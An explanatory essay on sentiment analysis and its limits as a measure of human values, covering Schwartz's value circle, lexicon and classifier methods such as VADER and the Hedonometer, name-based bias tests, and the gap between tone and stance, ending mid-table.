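# Sentiment analysis as a measure of human values

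## What sentiment is, what values are, and how one might lead to the other

Sentiment analysis is the automatic scoring of text for how positive or negative it is. The field took shape around 2000 with work on customer reviews, and companies, health agencies and governments now use it to track what people write about products, epidemics and policies (Mohammad, 2020, *Sentiment Analysis*). A more ambitious use would be to infer what people value from the feeling in their writing. Judging whether this is possible requires distinguishing several terms that everyday speech and much research conflate.

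Take a sentence that a resident might post online: "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again."

### The basic terms

Sentiment, in the narrow sense, is how positive or negative a text's language is, whatever its subject. The night-bus sentence, for example, is negative. A program can detect sentiment with a lexicon, a list of words with fixed positive or negative scores, or with a classifier, which learns from texts that people have labelled.

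Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is, whether that is a feeling or the thing a word names. Fury and death are unpleasant, for example, and a party is pleasant. Many researchers use "valence" and "sentiment" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish the feeling from the text. In Mohammad's example, a speaker says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is clearly bad, but the speaker may be a newsreader with no feeling about it.

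An emotion is a more specific state, such as anger, joy or fear. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, so valence alone cannot separate them, but anger is agitated and sadness usually is not. The emotion in the night-bus sentence is anger.

Stance is the author's position for or against a named target. The resident is for the night bus, even though every charged word in the sentence is negative. Mohammad cites a tweet from the 2012 American election predicting that Mitt Romney would make a terrible president. Its tone is negative, and its author probably favoured Barack Obama, whom the tweet does not mention.

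A preference ranks one option above another, and a person can state it or show it by choosing. For example, the resident might prefer keeping the night bus to having cheaper daytime tickets. The sentence doesn't show whether they do, because it mentions only one option.

Researchers have often used "sentiment" to mean several things at once. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) found it used for emotion, opinion, expected market movements and an undefined good–bad dimension. He then had three language models from that year label tweets for sentiment, valence and stance, with separate instructions for each. The sentiment labels mostly agreed with the valence labels. A researcher who used the sentiment labels to measure opinions about politicians could expect them to be right about two-thirds of the time at best.

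### Values, and Schwartz's circle

A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges what matters. Fairness is a value if a person applies it to buses, wages and school places alike. The most widely used account comes from Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) treats values as beliefs about desirable ends that apply across situations and guide how people choose and judge. People rank these beliefs by importance. Values differ from attitudes because an attitude concerns a particular thing, such as one bus route. The ranking matters because nearly everyone approves of both safety and pleasure, but people differ over which should come first.

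Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. (A later version of the scheme has 19.) The table pairs each of the ten with an invented reason for wanting a night bus.

| Value | What it aims at | A reason for wanting the night bus |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Coming and going without asking for a lift |
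| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Concerts in the city |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | A long evening with wine |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | A late shift that counts towards promotion |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Late trade at a bar that the writer owns |
| Security | Safety and stability | Not walking home alone in the dark |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Not waking the household for a lift |
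| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Getting home from midnight Mass |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | A sister who works nights at the hospital |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Fairness to shift workers without cars |

The ten values form a circle, and the table lists them in order around it, so universalism at the bottom is next to self-direction at the top. Neighbouring values have similar motives and tend to go together, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing novelty undermines custom, and pursuing personal success can get in the way of helping others. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, sums the circle up in two axes. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence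 (universalism, benevolence). Hedonism has elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz and others found this basic structure in samples from 67 countries, although people in different places rank the values differently.

Several of the reasons in the table could produce the same angry sentence. Safety, fairness and care for someone else are probably the most likely, but a reader cannot tell them apart from the wording. Survey researchers have long had this problem with opinion questions. Schwartz calls it hazardous to infer value priorities from particular opinions, since several values may support any one of them. A person who picks "protecting freedom of speech" as the top goal for the country is presumably tolerant, but could also belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. He also cites a study of a short questionnaire that sorts people into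 materialists and post-materialists. When the researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each group changed substantially. An online complaint is like a single opinion item that nobody designed, so his warning applies to it at least as much.

Text also adds a difficulty that questionnaires do not have, because it can express values its author does not hold. A held value is one that a person lives by and would endorse on reflection, while an expressed value is one that readers find in a text. If a press officer for the bus drivers' union wrote the night-bus sentence, readers might find fairness in it whatever the officer privately thought. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) mapped the Schwartz values across 11,616 Reddit communities. They present the result as a description of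 the communities and do not extend it to the members' backgrounds.

Even the values expressed in a text depend on who is reading it. For *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), five people marked the values in 50 short texts in which Dutch residents had justified their choices on local energy policy. Their agreement was 0.0144, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study was small, and the readers had 54 value labels to choose from, which the researchers later grouped into 20, but a figure that close to zero is hard to attribute to sample size alone.

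### How researchers check a measure

Nobody can observe a value directly, so a researcher has to measure something observable in its place, called a proxy. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) gives the example of past salary as a proxy for the quality of an employee. Using this proxy turns existing pay gaps between the sexes, or between racial groups, into apparent gaps in quality. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users claim it measures. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe a common way of skipping the validity check, in which a researcher takes a convenient numerical property of texts and renames it after a social concept. The number may instead reflect topic, style or length.

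The most common way to check is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement in pattern).

For yes-or-no labels, researchers often report an F1 score. Suppose that readers find the value of security in 80 posts out of a large collection. A classifier flags 50 posts, and the readers agree with 40 of those. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/80, or 0.5. F1 combines the two so that a high figure on one cannot make up for a low figure on the other:

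F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.3 ≈ 0.62

Borenstein and colleagues report an F1 of 0.72 for their program when classifying whether a Reddit post speaks for or against a value. They compared its output with labels that two people agreed on after discussing their differences, so the score concerns expressed values. *How we do things with words* (2019) argues more generally that where no objective answer exists, as is often the case with text, agreement with human labels is better evidence of reliability (that the measure repeats) than of validity.

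A better test of validity compares the measure with another that researchers have separate reasons to trust. For values, this is usually a questionnaire. In one that Schwartz designed, respondents read short portraits, such as one of a woman who thinks it important to come up with new ideas and do things her own way, and mark how much she is like them. He tested it on Israeli students by comparing it with his older survey, in which people rate values directly. Security scores from the two instruments correlated at 0.67. Power scores from the portraits correlated at 0.60 with the survey's scores for power, at 0.39 with those for achievement (its neighbour on the circle of values), and at −0.43 with those for universalism (on the opposite side). A good measure of power should show this whole pattern, which is far less likely to arise by chance than a single fairly high correlation.

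Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, ran a similar test and found that scores from text can be almost perfectly repeatable yet barely related to what the same people report when asked. They used 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI, all from stakeholders who had also answered survey questions about safety, rights and explainability (whether people can get reasons for a system's decisions). A language model scored every text five times on these concerns, and agreement between the runs was above 0.99. The correlation with the same stakeholders' survey answers was 0.029 for safety, 0.097 for explainability and 0.176 for rights. Even for rights, the text scores account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the answers. Part of the gap arises because the model measured how prominently a text raised a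 concern, while the survey recorded how strong the concern was. The stakeholders were also addressing a regulator in public, and business associations voiced more worry there than they reported in the survey. A private complaint about a bus may well track its author's views better.

Questionnaires need checking too, because people may claim values they do not hold. Researchers usually compare the answers with behaviour. Schwartz reports that, in studies from some twenty countries, his ten values relate to voting, choice of university subject, consumer purchases and environmental behaviour, among other things, as the theory predicts. He is defending his own instrument, but scores derived from text would need a comparable record before anyone could treat them as measures of the values people hold.

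### Why text attracts, and the steps from text to what people want

Surveys are slow and cost money. Schwartz's full survey has more than 50 items, too many for the European Social Survey, so he designed the 21-item version to fit into five or six minutes. People also answer surveys because someone asked them to, in words that someone else chose. Online text already exists in enormous quantities, costs little to process, and mostly comes from people who chose their own subjects, presumably ones they care about.

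Schwartz's theory offers a deeper reason, because it ties values closely to feeling. In his account, people who prize independence discuss it passionately, become aroused when something threatens it and are happy when they can express it. Strong feeling in a text might therefore indicate a value the writer holds. It might even reveal values the writer would not think to mention in a survey, since Schwartz holds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and mainly when two of them conflict. But he describes how values lead to feelings, while measuring values through sentiment requires inferring values from feelings. Even if threatened values produce anger, a writer's anger may have another cause.

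Specialists in educational testing assess arguments like this by writing out every inference between a raw observation and the decision based on it, and asking for evidence for each. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) stresses that any of these inferences may be unjustified. *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) explains that the conclusion of each step becomes the starting point of the next, and that the number of steps depends on the intended use. Getting from the night-bus sentence to a specification of what people want takes at least five steps.

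1. **From words to a score.** A program has to register that the sentence is negative. "Furious" makes this easy. Mohammad's example "Another Monday, and another week working my tail off" is harder, because it conveys frustration without one openly negative word.
2. **From tone to stance.** The score is negative and the sentence mentions the night bus. A program that puts these together carelessly will count the resident among the bus's opponents.
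3. **From expressed to felt emotion.** The resident may be exaggerating for effect, or writing on behalf of a campaign. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, answers the question of whether machines can ever infer a person's true emotional state with a flat no, though he thinks that they can infer some small part of it usefully in some contexts.
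4. **From feeling to valuing.** Real fury may owe more to a long wait in the rain than to any lasting standard, and be gone by morning. If a value does lie behind it, the anger alone does not identify which one.
5. **From measured values to a goal.** Suppose that the resident cares above all about a sister who works nights. A transport authority, or a machine that someone has told to serve residents' values, still does not know what the resident would give up for the bus, how to weigh the sister against people who want the money spent on schools, or whether a shared taxi would do just as well.

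Each of these steps can fail while the others hold. A flawless classifier at step 1 does not ensure that step 4 holds, and a correct reading of the resident's values at step 4 does not settle the trade-offs in step 5. Small failure rates also compound. If each step held independently in four cases out of five, all five would hold in about one case in three. Real failures are unlikely to be so evenly spread or so independent, so each step needs its own evidence.

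## How a text is turned into a sentiment score

Sentiment scores come from lexicons, classifiers and, more recently, general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction. Researchers still use all three. Lexicons are the oldest and the easiest to work through by hand.

### Word lists

The simplest lexicon methods only count words from a list. *VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) describes a version of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program popular with psychologists, that has 406 words for positive emotion and 499 for negative emotion. Every word on a list counts the same, so "exceptional" food and "okay" food get equal scores.

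Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, gave each word its own value instead. Their instrument, the Hedonometer, follows the mood of Twitter. They merged the 5,000 commonest words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times*) into a list of 10,222, and paid people online to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 (sad) to 9 (happy). A word's value is the mean of 50 ratings. "Laughter" came out at 8.50, "the" at 4.98, "greed" at 3.06 and "terrorist" at 1.30. The score of a text T is the weighted average

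h(T) = Σ hᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

where hᵢ is the value of word i and fᵢ is the number of times it occurs.

The sentence "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again" can be scored using illustrative values of 2.2 for "furious", 3.6 for "cut", 6.2 for "night" and 5 for each of the other six words. The nine words average 42/9, or about 4.7, just below the neutral 5. Because neutral words pull the average toward 5, Dodds and colleagues drop every word within one point of neutral. That leaves three words and an average of 12/3, or 4.0. "Night" still raises the score, even though the resident is complaining about losing the night bus.

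Dropping the neutral words leaves 3,686 on the list, and these make up only about 23 per cent of the words on Twitter. Dodds and colleagues accept that the method is unreliable for single sentences. They built it for billions of words, and at that scale the daily rises and falls in the score looked much the same over a wide range of cut-offs for neutral words.

VADER, by contrast, scores single posts. Hutto and Gilbert had ten people rate each of some 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms from −4 to 4, and kept about 7,500. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Two experts then read 800 strongly positive or negative tweets to find out what else changes the strength of a statement. The arithmetic is public, in a version of the program by Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*:

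1. Look up the value of each word.
2. If the word is in capitals and others are not, move its value 0.733 further from zero.
3. Check the three words before it. An intensifier such as "absolutely" moves the value up to 0.293 further from zero, and a word such as "slightly" moves it back by as much. A negation such as "not" multiplies it by −0.74.
4. If the text contains "but", halve the values before it and multiply those after it by 1.5.
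5. Add everything up, and strengthen the total by 0.292 for each exclamation mark, up to four.
6. Convert the total x into a score between −1 and 1 with x / √(x² + 15).

The last step compresses large totals. A total of 4 becomes 0.72, for example, and a total of 10 becomes 0.93. Because the total isn't divided by the number of words, length still affects the score. One "good" scores 0.44, and ten score 0.98. Hutto and Gilbert count scores above 0.05 as positive, scores below -0.05 as negative, and the rest as neutral.

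The table applies these rules to the night-bus sentence and some variants. The values of −3 for "furious" and −1 for "cut" are illustrative, while the value for "great" comes from VADER.

| Sentence | Values after the rules | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm furious that they cut the night bus again. | −3, −1 | −4 | −0.72 |
| I'm absolutely furious that they cut the night bus again. | −3.293, −1 | −4.293 | −0.74 |
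| I'm FURIOUS that they cut the night bus again. | −3.733, −1 | −4.733 | −0.77 |
| I'm not furious that they cut the night bus again. | +2.22, −1 | +1.22 | +0.30 |
| Great, they cut the night bus again. | +3.1, −1 | +2.1 | +0.48 |

The first three results are reasonable and the last two are wrong. Even so, VADER did very well when its developers tested it on 4,200 tweets. Its sorting into positive, neutral and negative matched the average judgement of 20 raters with an F1 of 0.96, while individual raters scored 0.84. One person's judgement includes quirks that averaging removes, and VADER's word values are themselves averages, so its higher score does not mean that it understands tweets better than people do. The test shows that VADER comes close to a typical reader's judgement of a typical tweet's tone.

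### Classifiers that learn from labels

A supervised classifier learns from labelled texts which features go with which label. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods, counts how many texts with each label contain each word. If "again" occurs in 3 per cent of the negative posts in the training set and 1 per cent of the positive ones, its presence triples the odds that a new post is negative. If "furious" multiplies the odds by 20 and "cut" doubles them, the odds that the night-bus sentence is negative are 120 to 1, assuming that the training set held equal numbers of negative and positive posts and that the other words make no difference. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, even when two words nearly always appear together.

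The classifier does better than the word lists here because it has learned to treat the weary "again" as negative, although few people would call the word negative by itself. But it learns anything that correlates with the labels. If people in the training set mostly mentioned buses to complain about them, "bus" becomes evidence of negativity and lowers the score of a cheerful post about a bus trip.

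More complex classifiers turn a whole sentence into a list of numbers that partly reflects word order, and often add lexicon scores as features. They still depend on the labelled examples. The organisers of a 2018 competition collected tweets by searching for emotion words and then had people label them. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, call this a fairly standard approach. It probably gives the resulting programs too little training on sentences without emotion words, such as Mohammad's complaint about another Monday.

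A classifier's accuracy figure means little unless the test set is known. According to Hutto and Gilbert, the best systems of the early 2010s correctly classified about 80 per cent of single sentences as positive or negative, but only around 60 per cent of social media posts when neutral was a third option.

### Prompted language models

With a large language model, the user writes an instruction in plain words, such as "Label this post as positive, negative or neutral", and the model returns a label. The user needs labelled examples only to check the results. Because the model has learned from a wide range of text, it can also use context that a word list ignores.

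The instruction given to the model now determines what the score means. Burnham also gave his three models 2,000 tweets that people had labelled for emotional valence, with equal numbers of positive, negative and neutral ones. All three models matched the human labels slightly but consistently better when he asked for valence than when he asked for "sentiment". His models date from 2024, and their much stronger successors probably make fewer plain mistakes. But researchers who use the newer models still have to choose which meaning of "sentiment" they want to measure.

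### Sentences that break the score

Negation is hard to score because it does more than reverse a word's meaning. VADER gives "not horrible" 1.85, almost the same as "good", though most people would take it as faint praise at best. VADER also looks for negation only in the three words before a sentiment word. Hutto and Gilbert chose this range because it catches nearly 90 per cent of the cases in which a negation flips the meaning. It misses the negation in "I don't think the new timetable is great" because "don't" is too far from "great", so the sentence gets a positive score of 0.62.

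Sarcasm uses positive words to convey a negative feeling, as in "Great, they cut the night bus again". VADER gives the phrase "yeah right" a fixed value of −2, but nobody could list every sarcastic phrase, since almost any compliment can be sarcastic. A current language model would probably recognise the sarcasm in the bus example, because few people would be glad about repeated cuts to a bus service. Without "again", the sentence is harder to judge, because a resident whose bedroom overlooks the stop could mean it sincerely. Neither a model nor a human reader could be sure without knowing who wrote it.

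Rhetorical questions cause a similar error. "Who thought it was a great idea to cut the night bus?" scores 0.48 in VADER, using the same values as before, because the program ignores a single question mark. With three question marks, the score rises to 0.56. The extra punctuation makes the writer sound angrier, but VADER uses it to strengthen the sentiment it has already assigned to the words, which here is wrongly positive.

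Requests and prayers name things that the writer lacks. In "Please let the night service be good this winter", the word "good" contributes 1.9, just as it would in a contented passenger's review. A prayer for a sick child may be full of words such as "healing" and "peace" because the child has neither. A word list scores what the writer hopes for, even though the writer may be afraid. This is a serious problem for studying values, since what people ask for is presumably among the better clues to what matters to them.

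A text about a bad event can score low even when the writer welcomes the news. The lowest day in the Hedonometer's first three years was 2 May 2011, when news broke that American forces had killed Osama bin Laden. Many Americans, who made up much of Twitter's user base, celebrated. But people can hardly discuss such an event without words like "terrorist", and the Hedonometer averages the scores of the words they use.

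The same word can also be positive in one setting and negative in another. A "catch" can be a hidden drawback in a contract or the fish a boat brings in. The Hedonometer fell on the day of the last episode of the television series *Lost*, partly because "lost" has a value of 2.76. To score *Moby Dick*, *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014) had to remove "cried", which in the novel means "shouted", and the surname "Coffin". Translation adds further errors. English-speaking raters took "lying" to mean telling falsehoods, but the researchers' translation program turned it into the Spanish for lying down.

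A larger lexicon can cover some of this. The 2025 version of one lexicon in Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* has about 55,000 terms, 10,000 of them multiword phrases. These phrases help with idioms, but not with words whose meaning depends on the rest of the text.

### What the labellers have to judge

Whether some of these count as errors depends on what the score should measure. For example, a person labelling Mohammad's sentence about the refugee crisis in Syria could defend "negative" or "neutral", depending on whether the question is about the event, the language, the speaker or the reader.

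Labellers without instructions will each choose their own question. Their disagreement then looks like carelessness, and taking a majority vote hides it without settling what they were judging. With instructions, they can agree closely and still produce labels that are useless for another purpose. The instruments in this section all had instructions, and these differed:

- The Hedonometer's raters recorded how a word made *them* feel.
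- VADER's raters chose the value that they thought "most other people" would give. Hutto and Gilbert found that this wording produced closer agreement.
- The 2018 competition defined its target as the mental state of the person who wrote the tweet.

VADER's wording is sensible for measuring a word's conventional tone, but it deliberately filters out personal differences in what people find good or bad, which is where their values would show. The competition's definition is the most ambitious, but a labeller reading one tweet can only guess at its writer's mental state, so even a program that matches the labels perfectly only reproduces those guesses.

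### The zero point

A score also needs a neutral point, and the middle of the scale is a poor one. Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2011), in *Positivity of the English language*, found that over 10,000 of the most common English words, taken together, lean clearly positive. Dodds and colleagues later extended the test to ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian. They took the most common words from 24 collections of text, such as books, news, tweets, subtitles and lyrics, and had native speakers rate them from 1 to 9, gathering about five million ratings. The median rating was above the neutral 5 in every collection. Rare words leaned positive almost as strongly as common ones.

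An average of 5.5 on the Hedonometer does not necessarily mean that a text is cheerful, because ordinary writing already scores above 5. How far above depends on the settings. Dodds and colleagues noticed that the Twitter baseline rose as they dropped more of the near-neutral words. A fixed cut-off such as VADER's 0.05 does not account for the usual score of the kind of text being studied. It is safer to compare a text with others of its kind, for example this week's posts about buses with last month's.

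Comparisons between languages are riskier. Spanish words had the highest average ratings of the ten languages and Chinese words the lowest. The kind of text also matters. Words from books had a lower median rating than words from Twitter in Russian, but a higher one in English and German. If Mexican posts about a policy score higher than Chinese ones, part of the gap may come from differences between the two vocabularies, or from how people in each country use a rating scale.

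Dodds and colleagues interpret the positivity bias as a sign that human sociality has shaped language, and suggest that it may be linked to the growth of human rights and the decline of violence. Their data cannot support that much because raters saw each word alone, so "happy" counted as positive whether people mostly write "I'm happy" or "I'm not happy". The bias is well established as a property of vocabulary, and that is enough to make ordinary text score above the middle of the rating scale.

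### The same sentence with a different name

The zero point can also shift with the person a sentence mentions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested this on the 219 systems that 50 teams submitted to the 2018 competition. Each system predicted either valence or the intensity of anger, fear, joy or sadness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Along with the ordinary test tweets, every system scored 8,640 short sentences whose purpose the teams learned only afterwards. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had generated these sentences from eleven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking". They filled in the person with pairs like "my mom" and "my dad", or with first names common among African Americans and among European Americans. An unbiased system should give both versions of a sentence the same score, because only the person differs.

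Most did not. For gender, only 5 of the 36 valence systems showed no statistically significant difference. Twenty-two scored the sentences about women as more positive, and nine those about men. Differences by race were more common still:

| Task | Systems | Higher with African American names | Higher with European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
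| Fear | 46 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 46 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 45 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Valence | 36 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness, and less joy, when a sentence contained an African American name. The differences were small, averaging less than 0.03 for gender and about 0.01 for race, although changing one gendered word moved some scores by as much as 0.34. Accuracy did not prevent these differences, and most of the systems without a significant difference did badly on the ordinary tweets.

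Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the causes in each system, but they could compare the systems with a simple classifier of their own, trained only on the competition's labelled tweets. It also showed small differences, so some of the bias must come from those tweets. But its racial differences were mostly in the opposite direction to those of the other systems, with slightly higher anger, fear and sadness scores for European American names. The other systems may therefore have acquired their racial differences from the extra lexicons and text collections that the teams added.

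The test is limited because its sentences are artificial and it compares texts *about* different groups, not texts *by* them. It also predates prompted language models, so its figures do not apply to them. The method still does, since anyone can swap the names in a set of sentences and run them again.

A difference of 0.01 would hardly matter for a single post, but it matters more when researchers average thousands of posts to compare groups, as most studies of public mood do. Suppose the scores of individual posts have a standard deviation of 0.2. Across 10,000 posts, the random error in the average shrinks to 0.2/√10,000, or 0.002, but a bias of 0.01 stays the same size. A city that compared posts about two neighbourhoods could find a statistically significant gap in mood that came entirely from the residents' names.

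## Why a text's tone does not give the author's position

A resident who writes "I'm furious that they cut the night bus again" wants the bus back. A neighbour who is glad to see it go might write "So happy, we can finally sleep!" A program could score the tone of both sentences correctly and still misjudge both people's views of the bus if it inferred those views from tone. Several studies have measured how often this second step of the inference, from tone to stance, fails.

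### What a stance detector has to decide

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author favours or opposes a target, such as a person, a policy or a claim. The researcher names the target in advance, and the usual labels are "favour", "against" and "neither". A sentiment classifier needs only the text, but a stance detector also needs the target, because the label depends on it. The night-bus sentence has a negative tone, but its label is "favour" if the target is the night bus, "against" if the target is whoever cut the bus, and "neither" if the target is cycle lanes.

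The same text can count as for or against a target, depending on how the target is worded. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that calls pregnant women "more than walking incubators" and insists on their rights. Its author probably supports the legalisation of abortion and opposes the pro-life movement.

People can express the same position in positive or negative language, because supporting one side of a dispute usually means opposing the other. A supporter of gun rights can praise gun ownership or attack gun controls. People also tend to complain when they lose something they like, so a bus route's most loyal passengers may sound the angriest when the council cuts it. The tone may also concern something other than the target, as with the tweet about Mitt Romney. Someone who tweets that Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate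 in the Republican field probably opposes Donald Trump. An author can also admit a fault in something they support, as in "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025).

### A test with perfect tone labels

A poor result from a sentiment program might only mean that the program mislabels tone. Mohammad and colleagues ruled this out by having people label the same tweets for tone and stance. They collected tweets on five subjects by searching for hashtags, then deleted those hashtags so they would not reveal the stance. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance. A few months later, at least five people judged whether its language was positive or negative, without being shown the subject. The final set has 4,163 tweets.

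The researchers then tested a simple rule on the 1,249 tweets they had set aside. The rule used the human tone labels, so it made no errors about tone. For each subject, it labelled all positive tweets "favour" and all negative ones "against", or the reverse, whichever scored better. The researchers compared this rule with always guessing the most common position on each subject. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and each is the mean of two F1 scores, one for finding the "favour" tweets and one for finding the "against" tweets.

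| Subject | Always guessing the commonest position | Perfect tone labels |
|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 42.1 | 65.8 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 42.1 | 34.3 |
| Feminist movement | 39.1 | 61.7 |
| Hillary Clinton | 36.8 | 62.2 |
| Legalisation of abortion | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Mean of the five subjects (macro-average) | 40.1 | 53.1 |
| All tweets pooled (micro-average) | 65.2 | 57.2 |

Which method is better depends on which of the two averages in the last rows is used. Within one subject, always guessing the same position gives an F1 of 0 for the other position, so the mean of the two cannot exceed 50. For atheism, 72.7 per cent of the test tweets are against. Guessing "against" every time has a precision of 72.7 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 of 84 for "against" and a mean of 42.

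Pooling the tweets removes this penalty. The guesser now uses both labels, because most climate tweets are in favour and most tweets on the other four subjects are against. Based on the published class shares, it correctly labels about 123 of the 304 "favour" tweets, all of them about climate. Its F1 for "favour" rises from zero to about 0.52, its F1 for "against" is about 0.78, and the mean is 0.65. It still gives every tweet on the same subject the same label, so it cannot distinguish between people discussing that subject.

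The macro-average is therefore the better measure of whether tone separates supporters from opponents. By that measure, tone helps overall (53.1 against 40.1), but it is barely better than guessing for abortion and worse than guessing for climate change.

Mohammad and colleagues also chose the rule's direction for each subject using the correct answers, which a researcher would not normally have. They must have reversed the rule for atheism, because counting positive tweets as support could not have scored above about 53, and the reported score is 65.8. About 59 per cent of the atheism test tweets are positive but only 14.5 per cent are in favour of atheism, presumably because many come from religious people writing warmly about God. A researcher who had only tone scores would have no reason to reverse the rule, and would probably conclude that atheism was popular.

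Mohammad and colleagues also built a classifier that learned from tweets labelled for stance, using short sequences of words and letters. It scored 69.0 on the pooled tweets. Adding scores from sentiment lexicons lowered this to 66.8, although the same addition raised a matching tone classifier from 73.3 to 78.9. The stance score dropped most for tweets whose opinion was about something other than the target, like the one about Jeb Bush. A version that also checked whether the tweet named the target scored 43.0 on these tweets, compared with 75.0 on tweets with opinions about the target itself. The tone classifier did equally well on both kinds, at 79.0 and 78.9. So the tone of these tweets is no harder to read, but a reader can't infer the stance from it without knowing how Bush and Trump are related.

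These tweets are not a fair sample of everyday writing. The researchers chose contentious subjects and deliberately included opinions about other targets, which makes tone look less useful than it might be elsewhere. But they also excluded the 28 per cent of tweets on which fewer than 60 per cent of the labellers agreed about stance, which are presumably among the hardest to classify.

### A Supreme Court nomination

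How well tone tracks position varies widely between debates. In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe (2023) compared three collections of political text. The first contained about 20,000 tweets on the Women's March, a protest in January 2017 against the incoming Trump administration. The second contained 7,146 answers mentioning Trump from a survey that asked people what made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried. Bestvater and Monroe took the tone of each answer from the question and the stance from the person's separate rating of Trump. The third contained 3,660 tweets from 2018 about Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee whom Christine Blasey Ford had accused of sexual assault.

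In the Trump answers, the correlation between tone and stance was 0.51. Positive answers came mostly from his supporters, with many exceptions, such as people who were proud of those resisting him. In the Kavanaugh tweets, the correlation was only 0.03. Both sides were angry. Kavanaugh's supporters were angry about the accusation and the delay it caused, and his opponents were angry that he might be confirmed.

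Bestvater and Monroe then trained two versions of BERT, a language model that researchers can adapt to a task with labelled examples. On the Kavanaugh tweets, the version trained on tone labels reached an F1 of 0.954 for tone, where 1 is perfect. When they used its output to measure stance, the F1 was 0.582; tossing a coin would give about 0.5. The version trained on stance labels reached 0.938 for stance. The model and the tweets were the same, so the difference came from whether the labels marked tone or stance.

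For a reader who knows the dispute, an author's position can be easier to judge than the tone. Two people independently labelled 200 of the Kavanaugh tweets. They agreed on the author's position in 98 per cent of them but on the tone in only 81 per cent, which is not much better than chance when nearly all the tweets are negative. One tweet read "Congratulations, Brett Kavanaugh! You've just won yourself another investigation." One labeller called it positive because of its words and the other called it negative because of its sarcasm, but both saw that the author opposed him.

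Tone was little better or worse as a guide to position when the language was stronger. Bestvater and Monroe used VADER to divide each collection into moderate and extreme texts, then measured the correlation between tone and stance in each group. For the Kavanaugh tweets, it was 0.05 among the moderate texts and 0.03 among the extreme ones. For the Women's March, it rose slightly, from 0.42 to 0.48, and for the Trump answers it was about the same in both groups.

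### How much of a real difference survives

Researchers usually want to compare groups rather than judge a single tweet. For example, they may want to know whether support for a policy is higher in one group than in another. Errors in classifying individual texts shrink the measured difference between groups by a calculable amount, even over thousands of posts.

Suppose that every author is either for or against a policy, and that a researcher counts each positive text as support. Call the true share of supporters in a group p. Two rates describe how well the method works:

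- Sensitivity, s, is the share of supporters whose texts are positive.
- Specificity, c, is the share of opponents whose texts are negative.

The positive texts come from two sources. Supporters who write positively make up s × p of the group, and opponents who write positively make up (1 − c) × (1 − p). The apparent level of support, q, is the sum:

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

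Now compare two groups with the same s and c. The term (1 − c) is the same for both and disappears when one subtracts one group from the other:

q₁ − q₂ = (s + c − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (s + c − 1). This factor is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If it is negative, the measured order of the groups is the reverse of the true order.

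Suppose true support for the night bus is 90 per cent in one town and 10 per cent in another, and a measure based on tone correctly classifies 60 per cent of supporters and 60 per cent of opponents. Apparent support is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 per cent, in the first town and 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 42 per cent, in the second. The measure multiplies the true gap between the towns by 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so a gap of 80 points appears as 16.

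Bestvater and Monroe publish the counts needed to calculate the factor for real texts. These figures use their tone labels directly, so a program that also made mistakes about tone would usually do worse.

| Texts | Supporters' texts that are positive | Opponents' texts that are negative | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the Women's March | 78% | 81% | 0.59 |
| Survey answers about Trump | 74% | 78% | 0.51 |
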